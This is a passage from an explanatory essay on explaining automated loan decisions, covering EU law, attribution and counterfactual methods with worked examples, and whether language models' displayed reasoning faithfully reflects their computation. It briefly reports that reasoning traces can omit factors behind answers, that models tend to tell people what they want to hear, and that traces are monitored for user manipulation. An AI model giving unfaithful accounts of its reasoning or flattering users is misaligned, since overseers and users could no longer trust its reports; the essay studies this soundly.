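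The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of how the system worked and of the result. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. It must do this however complex the process is. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

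The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The invented lender could write, "If your debt payments had been 26 percent of your income instead of 40 percent, you would have scored 402 and we would have approved the loan." (Supplying the lender's formula might also be enough, because it has only three inputs and a court might not consider it complex. The ruling doesn't settle that.)

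The same article of the GDPR gives people access to the personal data itself. For the applicant whose debt figure still included a repaid car loan, this could matter more than the explanation. An American notice could lawfully list only "debt payments" as the reason, while an applicant in the EU could ask for the data, see the 40 percent figure and point out the mistake.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets limited what it had to disclose. Under the ruling, a company that makes this argument must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that a country can't decide the question in advance, because the authority or court must weigh each case.

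### The AI Act

The GDPR's right applies only to fully automated decisions, so it may not cover those of a lender whose loan officers make the final decision. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, covers some of these decisions and creates two duties, owed to different people.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make the system's operation transparent enough for the deployer, the Act's term for the business using it, to interpret the output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy, limitations and, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. Article 13 gives a refused applicant no direct right to this information. A lender that builds its own model is both provider and deployer, so in effect it owes the information to its own staff.

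Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that deployers make about them based on the output of high-risk AI systems. It covers most of the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those that assess people's credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so it matters most when a human takes part in the decision. A lender might try to satisfy it by saying that a model scored the application, the score was too low and an officer confirmed the refusal. It is unclear from the wording whether the "main elements" include the reasons for the score.

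In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For systems listed in Annex III, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the affected uses. For AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

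According to the law firm Steptoe, the amendments change the dates only of duties that they specifically address. They don't mention Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it will probably be of little use to applicants for some time, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed until December 2027. Under a separate transitional provision, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts a lender's existing credit model from Article 86 as well as Article 13, possibly for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

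These amendments didn't change the GDPR, so a fully automated refusal remains the easier case for an applicant in the EU. However, they are part of a wider package that the European Commission published in November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Anyone relying on the exact wording of the GDPR should check whether another part of the package has changed it.

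### Can explanations satisfy a bank supervisor?

Banks also have to justify their models to supervisors, who can demand far more than an applicant can. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, reviews the guidelines on models in several countries. Few of the guidelines mention explainability, but many require it in effect. For example, senior managers are expected to understand a model well enough to challenge it.

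According to the paper, the two Dutch financial supervisors, De Nederlandsche Bank and the Authority for the Financial Markets, pointed out in 2024 that AI models might not meet some of the rules for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. One rule requires a model's results to be "plausible and intuitive". An AI model can produce an estimate that isn't intuitive but is better than a traditional model's. A bank might then meet this rule more easily with an unfaithful explanation than with a faithful one.

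Pérez-Cruz and colleagues doubt that deep neural networks could meet a strict requirement to explain how they reached an outcome. They warn that existing methods can misrepresent a model's decision, give drastically different explanations after a small change in the input, or produce plausible but misleading explanations. There is also no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. They suggest that supervisors could still allow complex models that perform better, provided that banks add safeguards. For capital calculations, supervisors might restrict such models to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum for the model's result. This seems more honest than accepting a post-hoc explanation as proof that the bank understands its model, but a safeguard on capital doesn't give applicants the reasons they need.

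### Whether the stated reason is true

The GDPR requires explanations given to applicants to be intelligible, and ECOA's notices are supposed to educate consumers, but neither rule requires a company to test its wording on readers before sending it.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can tell that the decision was really based on it. The Court required an explanation of what the company actually did, and told Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the score it had disclosed and the profile behind the refusal. But it did not generally require the proposed list of other people's scores. If a company claims that the necessary material is secret or contains other people's data, it must show that material to an authority or court. A company that sends a plausible but false explanation and claims no secrecy may avoid that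 scrutiny unless someone complains.

CK had reason to be suspicious because a very good score didn't fit with a refusal. Most false explanations would be harder to spot. Suppose a post-hoc method names time in the job as the main reason for a refusal, but the lender's model doesn't use that factor. A letter giving that reason would break the American rule that reasons must describe factors actually scored, and in the EU it would misstate the procedure applied. The applicant couldn't discover the error from the letter, and the lender might not know either if it had never tested the method against the model.

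## Choosing an explanation for a scoring model

A lender that has to give reasons for a refusal can get them in four main ways. It can use a model simple enough to read, or it can keep a complex model and divide the score among the inputs, approximate the model with a simple formula for applicants similar to the one refused, or search for changes that would have led to approval. These methods explain different things about the decision, so they can produce different reasons for the same applicant even when each is applied correctly.

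### Models that people can read

The invented lender's formula is a readable model, so it needs no separate method to explain its results. Readable models can take other forms. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) covers lists of criteria, each worth points that a person can add up by hand. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. A *generalised additive model* replaces each fixed weight with a curve, so an extra $1,000 of income can earn more points at a low income than at a high one. The best-known recent version is Microsoft's Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its predictions as a simple sum of the features' contributions, which users can plot one by one. An EBM can also include tables for selected pairs of inputs, so it could represent a rule that debt counts double for people new to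 their jobs.

Readable models stop being readable when they get too big. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) counted the parts a reviewer would have to inspect in models trained on 24 real datasets. EBMs averaged 2,278 table cells. XGBoost, a popular method that adds up many decision trees and is not considered readable, averaged 1,674 tree endpoints. An EBM is easier to read than its count suggests, because its cells form charts while XGBoost's endpoints are scattered over many trees, but an applicant won't study either model. Krishnamoorthy's own compact models had about 140 parts.

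### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution explains why a model scored an applicant differently from a reference, such as the average applicant. It assigns one number to each input, and these numbers add up to the difference between the two scores.

For the loan formula this is simple arithmetic. Suppose the average applicant in one year earns $50,000, spends 35 percent of it on debt and has been in the job for three years, which gives a score of 425. The refused applicant, with $40,000, 40 percent and two years, scored 360, a difference of −65 points. Income accounts for 4 × (40 − 50) = −40 points of the difference, debt for −3 × (40 − 35) = −15, and time in the job for 10 × (2 − 3) = −10.

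When inputs interact, the contribution of one depends on the values of the others. *Shapley attribution* deals with this by averaging. It adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Start with the reference person's data and switch the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. Repeat this for every possible order of switching, then average the changes for each input. In symbols, the share of input i is

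φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that doesn't contain i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is the change in the score when i is switched to the applicant's value after the inputs in S.

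In the altered loan model, debt counts double for anyone with less than three years in the job. The refused applicant now scores 240, while the average applicant, with exactly three years, still scores 425. If the average applicant's values are switched to the refused applicant's one at a time, income accounts for 40 points of the 185-point gap in any order. If debt switches before time in the job, debt lowers the score by 15 points and time in the job then lowers it by 130. In the opposite order, time in the job lowers the score by 115 points and debt then lowers it by 30. The Shapley shares are the averages, 22.5 points for debt and 122.5 for time in the job.

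This division has a mathematical justification. Pratama and Tseng (2026) note in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* that only Shapley's rule satisfies a particular set of three requirements, one of which is that the shares add up correctly. But the requirements don't determine which reference to use. SHAP, the usual software, typically averages over a sample of people. Pratama and Tseng used 200 applicants from their training data.

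The number of sets doubles with each additional input. A computer can easily go through the 128 sets for seven inputs, but 20 inputs have more than a million, so SHAP often uses a random sample. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues warn in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2026) that two runs on the same applicant can then identify different inputs as important.

Mixing two people's data can also create applicants who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. The model's scores for these applicants still affect the shares. Pratama and Tseng cite research showing that someone who wants to hide what a model does can exploit this.

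A more ordinary problem arises when one input summarises others. Pratama and Tseng trained an ensemble, a combination of several models, on 32,581 loan applications. The inputs included whether the applicant had defaulted before and a loan grade from A to G, which already reflected credit history. Past default was one of the most important inputs in a simple model of the same data, but it ranked sixteenth out of 17 in the ensemble because the grade already accounted for its effect. A refusal letter based on these attributions would mention the grade and leave out the default that had lowered it. Pratama and Tseng point out that such a letter could describe the model accurately and still be misleading about the decision.

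The way a lender prepares its data can also change the explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, kept a model fixed and grouped the values of one numerical input into bands. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8 percent of cases, but in 45 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the set-up, the SHAP values changed a lot while the class stayed the same. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed, so a letter that lists the main reasons in order is probably safer than one that gives the number of points each reason took off the score.

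### A simple stand-in near one applicant

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, starts from a model and an applicant. It invents many neighbours by varying the applicant's data, runs the model on each of them, and fits a simple formula to the results, with close neighbours counting for more than distant ones. Pratama and Tseng write this as choosing the formula g that makes the following as small as possible:

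Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−distance² ÷ σ²)

The sum covers all the neighbours z. The model's output for a neighbour is f(z), the weight π(z) shrinks with the neighbour's distance from the applicant, σ sets how quickly it shrinks, and Ω(g) penalises complicated formulas. LIME produces a set of slopes that describe how the score would respond to small changes in this applicant's data.

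The slopes of the original loan formula are its weights, 4, −3 and 10, for every applicant. Time in the job looks most important because it has the largest slope. If it were measured in months instead of years, its slope would be about 0.8 and it would look least important. Putting the inputs on a common scale avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the scale.

LIME works less well on the altered model. If all the close neighbours have less than three years in the job, the slope for time is 10 points per year. The applicant needs another 160 points, which would take 16 years at that rate. Four years are actually enough, because after one more year debt stops counting double and the score jumps by 130 points. A wider neighbourhood would include the jump, but no straight line fits both sides of it well.

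*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that users also have to decide how many inputs the stand-in model may use. In that paper's tests, SHAP was more stable than LIME. Patel repeated explanations of the same cases and also found LIME less consistent than SHAP, by a factor of 2.5 to 4.6.

### What would have changed the decision

A search for counterfactual explanations needs a model, an applicant and a desired outcome, plus rules about which inputs can change and how to compare the sizes of changes. It produces one or more altered applications that the lender would have approved. Martens and colleagues contrast this with SHAP in an example where a rejected applicant receives a list of 100 important features, although an extra $200 of income would have been enough for approval.

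The refused applicant would be approved with an income of $50,000, debt payments of 26.7 percent of income, or four more years in the job. Which change is smallest depends on how the search measures them. The rise in income is the smallest in percentage terms, at 25 percent. But the formula counts income in thousands of dollars, so in its units the four years are a smaller change than 10 for income or 13.3 percentage points for debt payments. Neither measure accounts for which change the applicant would find easiest.

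The $50,000 figure also assumes that debt stays at 40 percent of income. If debt payments stay at $16,000 a year instead and income is I thousand dollars, they make up 1,600 ÷ I percent of income. The applicant then needs

300 + 4I − 3 × (1,600 ÷ I) + 20 = 400

which gives the lower figure of about $46,100. Without the 20 points for time in the job, which a move to a new employer would wipe out, the answer is about $49,300. A search that treats the inputs as independent won't find either figure.

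Counterfactuals can reveal more than a lender intends. Here, $10,000 of income, 13.3 percentage points of debt and four years in the job would each make up the same shortfall, so the weights must be in the ratio 4 to 3 to 10. A competitor who guessed that the model was a weighted sum could work out the whole approval rule from one applicant's three counterfactuals.

A decision usually has many valid counterfactuals, so a lender can also pick the ones it likes. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that sends a woman a letter saying she needed a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan. The letter is accurate, but the bank withholds another true counterfactual, that it would have approved her if she were a man.

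### How presentation decides the advice

Attributions change with the comparison group, just as the reasons in an American refusal letter do. If the average approved applicant earns $52,000, spends 20 percent of it on debt and has nine years in the job, that applicant scores 538. The gap is now 178 points, and the order of the reasons is reversed, with time in the job accounting for 70 points, debt for 60 and income for 48.

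| Explanation | Income | Debt payments | Time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | +4 per $1,000 | −3 per percentage point | +10 per year |
| Compared with the average applicant | −40 | −15 | −10 |
| Compared with the average approved applicant | −48 | −60 | −70 |
| Single change needed for approval | to $50,000 | to 26.7% | to 6 years |

Every figure in the table is calculated exactly from the same formula and the same application, so none of the disagreement comes from approximation or from not knowing how the model works.

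It can still affect what the applicant does. If a new employer offers them a salary of $47,000, a letter that gives low income as the main reason makes the offer look like a good way to get the loan, while a letter that gives short time in the job makes it look risky. If the applicant accepts and debt payments stay at $16,000, the score rises to 386 and the lender refuses again. The same salary from the current employer would raise it to 406, and the lender would approve the loan. The applicant couldn't work this out from either list of reasons.

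Attributions add up to the distance from the reference, which is 65 or 178 points here, so they don't show the 40-point shortfall either. A lender could prevent some of the confusion by naming the comparison group and stating the shortfall.

### When the methods disagree

When attribution methods disagree about a complex model, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things and how much from approximation error. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists considered methods to disagree when they gave different top features, ranked features in a different order, or showed the same input raising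 the score under one method and lowering it under another. They didn't mind if the numbers differed, because the methods use different scales.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset, on reoffending by criminal defendants, had seven inputs. For a neural network trained on it, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 inputs, and even stronger on news articles, where most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the top words. On images, LIME and SHAP largely agreed about which regions mattered, but two other methods' rankings of individual pixels were almost unrelated.

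More recent credit studies have found the same problem. In Pratama and Tseng's study, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs but only one of their top three, and LIME's top input ranked eleventh under SHAP. The researchers had planned to average the two rankings and take the top four reasons, but they concluded that the average was "not the consensus of anything". In a case study in *XALIGN* (2026), even two versions of SHAP disagreed about the effect of an applicant's age.

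People who face these disagreements have no agreed way to settle them. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements where it was an option. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants said they had run into such disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the disagreements, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The paper's figure of 86 percent who use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do is based on these 14 people.

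Choosing an explanation because it matches intuition is a bad habit, because it favours plausibility over accuracy. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another, and said that only the first explanation made the prediction trustworthy. But if the model had learned to favour bankrupt applicants, the second explanation would be more useful because it would reveal this.

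*XALIGN* recommends showing users where explanation methods conflict and treating those areas as uncertain. This would suit a risk manager better than an applicant, who needs a definite reason. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. That might make the models easier to explain, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Choosing between methods requires testing how faithfully each one reflects the model.

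### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. Pratama and Tseng trace her argument to the failures of methods like SHAP and LIME, which can be unstable and easy to fool. Another reason to use a readable model is that if an explanation matched the black-box model for every applicant, the lender could use the explanation to make the decisions instead. If it doesn't match, some applicants will get wrong reasons.

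The argument would be weaker if readable models made much worse decisions, but Rudin thinks there is often no need to trade accuracy for readability. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she co-wrote, calls it almost magical that simple and accurate models exist for so many real datasets.

Critics mainly argue that complex models are more accurate and worse predictions also harm people, and that readable models may not be easier to explain in practice. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy problems that supports Rudin in finding no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. But the study also found that readable models had no inherent advantage in explainability. The loan formula shows how both findings could be true, because it is completely readable but the lender still has to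 choose a comparison before writing the letter.

### How much accuracy readable models cost

Researchers usually compare scoring models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random borrower who defaults as riskier than a random borrower who repays. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The traditional readable model in lending is *logistic regression*, which computes a weighted sum, like the loan formula, and converts it into a probability.

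Three recent credit studies compared it with complex models. Pratama and Tseng used one public dataset. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) used credit card data from Taiwan. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 datasets. One of the methods was TabPFN-3, a neural network already trained on large numbers of artificial tables. Krishnamoorthy's 24 datasets covered credit, marketing, health and pricing, and an EBM did best on them among the readable models.

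| Study | Readable model | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Pratama and Tseng | Logistic regression, 0.866 | Ensemble, 0.954 |
| Kanziga and colleagues (Taiwan) | Logistic regression, 0.719 | XGBoost, 0.775 |
| Baesens and colleagues (six datasets, 15% defaults) | Logistic regression, 0.716 | TabPFN-3, 0.783 |
| Krishnamoorthy | EBM, 0.908 | LightGBM, 0.909 |

Logistic regression lost between 0.056 and 0.088, which can affect many people. At the cut-offs that Pratama and Tseng chose, it would have refused 570 of the 5,095 test applicants who repaid, while the ensemble would have refused 40. It also missed 473 of the 1,422 defaults, while the ensemble missed 364. The 530 extra refusals weigh against the argument that logistic regression is better for applicants.

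The EBM lost almost nothing, and other broad comparisons support this result. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2026), a systematic review, found that neural networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs, but that additive models performed only modestly worse for many purposes. Much of the performance that readable models seem to lose may therefore come from using straight lines. Pratama and Tseng didn't test an additive model, so their study can't show how much of the gap one would have closed.

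On the real datasets, Krishnamoorthy's compact models and a similar rule-based method scored about 0.90, roughly 0.01 below the EBM, but had about one-sixteenth as many parts.

How models compare also depends on the data. When Baesens and colleagues reduced the share of defaults to 0.25 percent, logistic regression (0.689) slightly beat CatBoost (0.683), one of the strongest conventional methods, though TabPFN-3 still led with 0.718. TabPFN-3's predictions depend partly on the example loans the lender supplies alongside each application. Baesens and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether attributions for such models stay stable when the examples change.

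Kanziga and colleagues tried a compromise in which logistic regression makes the basic prediction and a complex model corrects it. On the Taiwanese data this matched XGBoost, with an AUC of 0.776, but the researchers considered the predictions fully interpretable for only 6.3 percent of borrowers. They also used the method to predict who had a bank account, with survey data from four East African countries. There the complex model dominated 18 percentage points more often for rural people than for urban people, and 32 points more often for people with at most primary education than for the better educated. A lender that used this design could give its least reliable explanations to the people who already have the most trouble getting credit.

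For decisions based on tables of data, as in most lending, Rudin's argument looks strong, provided that the readable model is a modern additive one such as an EBM. A lender can check this by training an EBM and its preferred complex model on its own data, then counting how many good applicants each would refuse and how many defaults each would miss. If the difference is small, the readable model is the better choice, because the lender can calculate reasons and counterfactuals exactly. If the difference is large, the lender might reasonably keep the complex model, but should then give applicants counterfactuals it has tested on that model, with linked inputs changing together, and give loan officers attributions that name the comparison group.

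## What a language model's displayed reasoning is

A lender might use a language model to read letters, payslips and bank statements, because a scoring formula can't. Many language models write out what looks like their reasoning before they answer. Users usually see a rewritten version of that text, and even the original reflects only part of how the model reached its answer, so a separate explanation method may still be needed.

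### From activations to the screen

Suppose a loan officer gives a language model the refused applicant's file and asks whether the debt figure of 40 percent is right. The file includes a letter confirming that the applicant has repaid a car loan. The software splits the file into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and the model's layers turn them into intermediate values called *activations*. The model uses these values to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

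The model first writes a *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought. In this case it might write that the applicant's debt payments of $16,000 a year include $6,000 for a car loan, that the letter gives no account number but probably refers to the same loan, and that the remaining $10,000 is 25 percent of income. The same model then writes the final answer: "The debt figure should be 25 percent. The corrected score is 405, so the application qualifies."

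The officer might not see the trace. Many providers use software to condense it into a *reasoning summary*, such as "Checked the debt figure against the repayment letter and recalculated the score." If the officer later asks the model why it gave that answer, its reply is a *self-explanation*.

In this example, the missing account number appears in the trace but not in the summary or the answer. It is the only detail that would have given the officer a reason to call the car lender.

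| Layer | What produces it | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | The main model | Nothing, but people can't read them directly |
| Reasoning trace | The main model | Anything the model computed without putting it into words |
| Reasoning summary | Often a different model | Doubts, abandoned attempts and intermediate results |
| Final answer | The main model | Most of the support for the conclusion |
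| Self-explanation | Whichever model receives the question | The trace, if that model no longer has access to it |

A reasoning trace is the same kind of text as an answer. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) demonstrates this with gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with published weights. The model learned in training to put one marker before its analysis and another before its final answer, and software uses these markers to send the two to different places. Nothing in this process checks whether the analysis describes the model's computation.

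### What users and developers can see

According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, the reasoning that Claude models display is a summary written by a different model and "never the raw chain of thought". On Claude 5 and later models, and a few earlier ones, developers receive the summary only if they ask for it, and no setting gives them the raw chain of thought. Anthropic also withholds some parts of the reasoning for safety and returns them only in encrypted form. Developers pay for every token of the raw chain of thought, including those they never see.

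Some Claude models also write short progress updates for the person watching them work, such as "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token." When a developer turns on summaries of the reasoning trace, the updates arrive in the same format as the summaries, so the developer can't tell the two apart.

OpenAI doesn't release the reasoning traces of its hosted models. Developers have to request summaries, and for the latest models they may first have to verify their organisation. OpenAI's guide includes a sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary describes the answer as a well-known fact, then turns to the tone of the reply and includes the line "it might be nice to add just a hint of that charm". The final answer is one plain sentence. Readers can learn something from the summary about how the model chose its wording, but nothing about how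 it retrieved "Paris".

Google provides summaries of the reasoning of its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models on request, and charges for the full reasoning traces behind them. Google warns in its Japanese documentation, *Gemini の思考* ("Gemini's thinking"), that some content, such as images, may have no text summary even when summaries are requested.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasoning that seven providers showed as of March 2026. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed raw reasoning in their apps and through their APIs, the interfaces that other companies' software uses. OpenAI and Google showed summaries in both. xAI showed summaries in its app and no readable reasoning through its API. The paper lists Anthropic's API as showing raw reasoning, with Claude Opus 4 as the example, but this conflicts with Anthropic's current documentation.

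DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral also publish weights for many of their models. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can read everything it generates. A customer of a company that uses the model still sees only what that company decides to display.

Provider settings also affect self-explanations. Suppose the officer asks, "Why did you change the debt figure?" By default, OpenAI's models released before GPT-5.6 can't access their reasoning from earlier turns, so they have to construct a reason that fits the visible conversation. GPT-5.6 models and recent Claude models do use earlier reasoning by default, but it can disappear when a developer switches models. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1. If the officer got an answer from Fable and asked Opus to explain it, Opus would give a guess about Fable's work, written in the first person.

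### Why companies withhold traces

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) why it wouldn't show users the raw reasoning trace. The company wanted to be able to monitor traces for signs of, for example, manipulating the user, so it couldn't train the model to make its traces comply with policies or please users. It didn't want to show users a trace without such training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and admitted that the decision had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it tried to teach the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

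The monitoring argument is a good reason not to train a model on how people react to its traces, but a weaker reason to hide them, because a company could show traces to users without training on their reactions. An unpolished trace could also embarrass the company or help its competitors, which probably matters more. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other companies from training their models on OpenAI's reasoning. OpenAI's current guide cites safeguards against this practice, known as distillation, but as the reason for deleting stored reasoning in certain cases, such as when a developer switches model families. Anthropic's stated reason for showing summaries is "preventing misuse", which it doesn't explain further.

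Raw traces can also be hard to use. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users, most of them researchers or engineers, and asked them to examine a trace containing errors. Several found such traces too long and repetitive, and four said they couldn't follow the path from premises to conclusions. They wanted a shorter format that highlighted assumptions and turning points. A good summary might provide that, but these users also wanted to check individual steps, which a summary may omit.

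Developers have complained about hidden traces from the start. Willison, who builds software on language models, called it "a big step backwards" that he could run a complex prompt and not see key details of how the model had handled it. More recent complaints are about the summaries. In July 2026, contributors to *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reported that summaries had vanished from Codex, the company's coding tool. After a partial fix, one of them compared Codex with the paid API on a puzzle in which the solver has three weighings on a balance scale to find the one counterfeit among 12 coins and determine whether it is heavy or light.

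Both requests named the same model and asked for a detailed summary. Codex returned five headings, including "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle". The API returned full paragraphs, but the one quoted in the thread was mostly about how to word the answer. Nobody could use either to check a solution to the puzzle. The two requests would have produced different traces, but that doesn't explain the difference in format, which most likely arose because the services were configured differently.

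Summaries can also be missing for technical reasons. A reply in the thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* called the omissions "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when a request gave the model access to tools. A responder in another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, reproduced a fault that left concise summaries empty on three GPT-5 models. A missing summary therefore does not show that the model answered without producing a reasoning trace.

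### How a trace can help without being a record

Models answer hard problems better when they can write a trace. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that this doesn't show that the trace describes how the model found the answer. The paper uses the analogy of a person solving a problem on a whiteboard while their memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board, think, and add one word. They would write whatever they needed in order to continue, perhaps in abbreviations that nobody else would understand, and leave out most of their thinking between words.

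A language model works under a similar restriction. If M is the model and S₀ is the user's input, the text grows like this:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

A language model takes all the text so far and produces one more token, which the software adds to the end before running the model again. Each run can do only a limited amount of computation, but writing tokens lets the model use results from one run in the next, so it can solve problems too large for a single run. The text holds all the information that carries over between runs. Most systems also store some activations to save time, but the model could recompute these from the text.

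Levy and colleagues therefore describe the trace as *state*, a term from computing for the information that a process needs in order to continue. Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number is the sum of products of the earlier ones:

Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀, with C₀ = 1

To find the sixth number in the sequence, a program multiplies the first five in pairs and adds the products: 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. If it writes down only the results and not the multiplications, its "trace" is 1, 1, 2, 5, 14. The program needs every one of these numbers to reach 42, but a reader who didn't know the rule couldn't be sure of that from the list. A program that worked out two numbers at a time and wrote down only the second would show just 1 and 5 before the answer.

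The written symbols may not mean what they seem to. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that adds 10 to each number before writing it down and subtracts 10 when reading it back. Its trace would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, but its answer would still be right. Similarly, a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might serve a different function for a language model than a reader would assume.

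This shows that a trace can be useful without being a faithful explanation. Levy and colleagues go further and state that traces *are not* faithful explanations. The studies they cite support only the weaker conclusion that traces sometimes omit factors that affected the answer, as experiments with planted hints have found, and that researchers can train models to answer correctly after writing irrelevant text. Neither finding establishes how often an ordinary trace is misleading.

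Language models may also have less freedom than the Catalan program. As Levy and colleagues acknowledge, models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which may incline them to use words with their usual meanings. A private code might take extra computation and depart from the patterns they learned. The researchers think it is an open question whether one text can be both an efficient working memory and a clear account for a reader. A trace that had to describe every calculation might help the model less in solving the problem.

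A trace can also provide evidence about what caused an answer, even when it doesn't describe the causes well. The trace so far is part of the model's input at every step, so the "$10,000" in the loan example may have affected the answer, although details in a trace sometimes have no effect. If a long calculation is too much for a single run, some intermediate results have to pass through the text. So a trace of such a calculation is probably more informative than one for a quick judgement, such as whether an applicant seems reliable, which the model might have made before writing the trace.

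### A record or an argument?

Some providers encourage developers to treat displayed reasoning as a record of what caused the answer. When a response isn't what they expected, Google advises developers to read the summaries to see how Gemini "arrived at its conclusion". OpenAI was more careful in 2024. It wrote that a trace allowed it to "read the mind" of the model, assuming the trace was faithful and legible. A developer who sees only a summary also has to assume that the summary is faithful to the trace.

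Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, prefer to treat displayed reasoning as an argument for the reader to evaluate. They use the term "self-explanation" for both reasoning traces and explanations given on request, and consider both "questionably faithful". They argue that a language model has no access to the process that generated its output, that asking for an explanation can change the answer, and that models tend to tell people what they want to hear. But the text can bring out assumptions, uncertainties and alternatives. In medicine, for example, a model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor.

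Their point about access may be too strong. If the trace is still available, a model that rereads the conversation recomputes the trace's activations, so some information about the earlier process remains, though the model may not report it accurately. If the provider has dropped the trace, the model computes different activations because it is reading a different text.

The argument view suits the loan officer's question well. The officer can check that $10,000 is 25 percent of $40,000 and that the letter refers to the right loan without knowing how the model reached its conclusion. The argument would be just as good if a colleague had written it, or if the model had guessed 25 percent and found the reasons afterwards.

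Yet Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and they describe actionability as a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it. These statements are hard to reconcile with their claim that self-explanations can be highly actionable even when their faithfulness is questionable. If acting safely requires faithfulness, the doctor would have to establish that the text reflects the model's computation before using any of its evidence. If the text is only an argument, the doctor should check the evidence, and faithfulness doesn't matter much.

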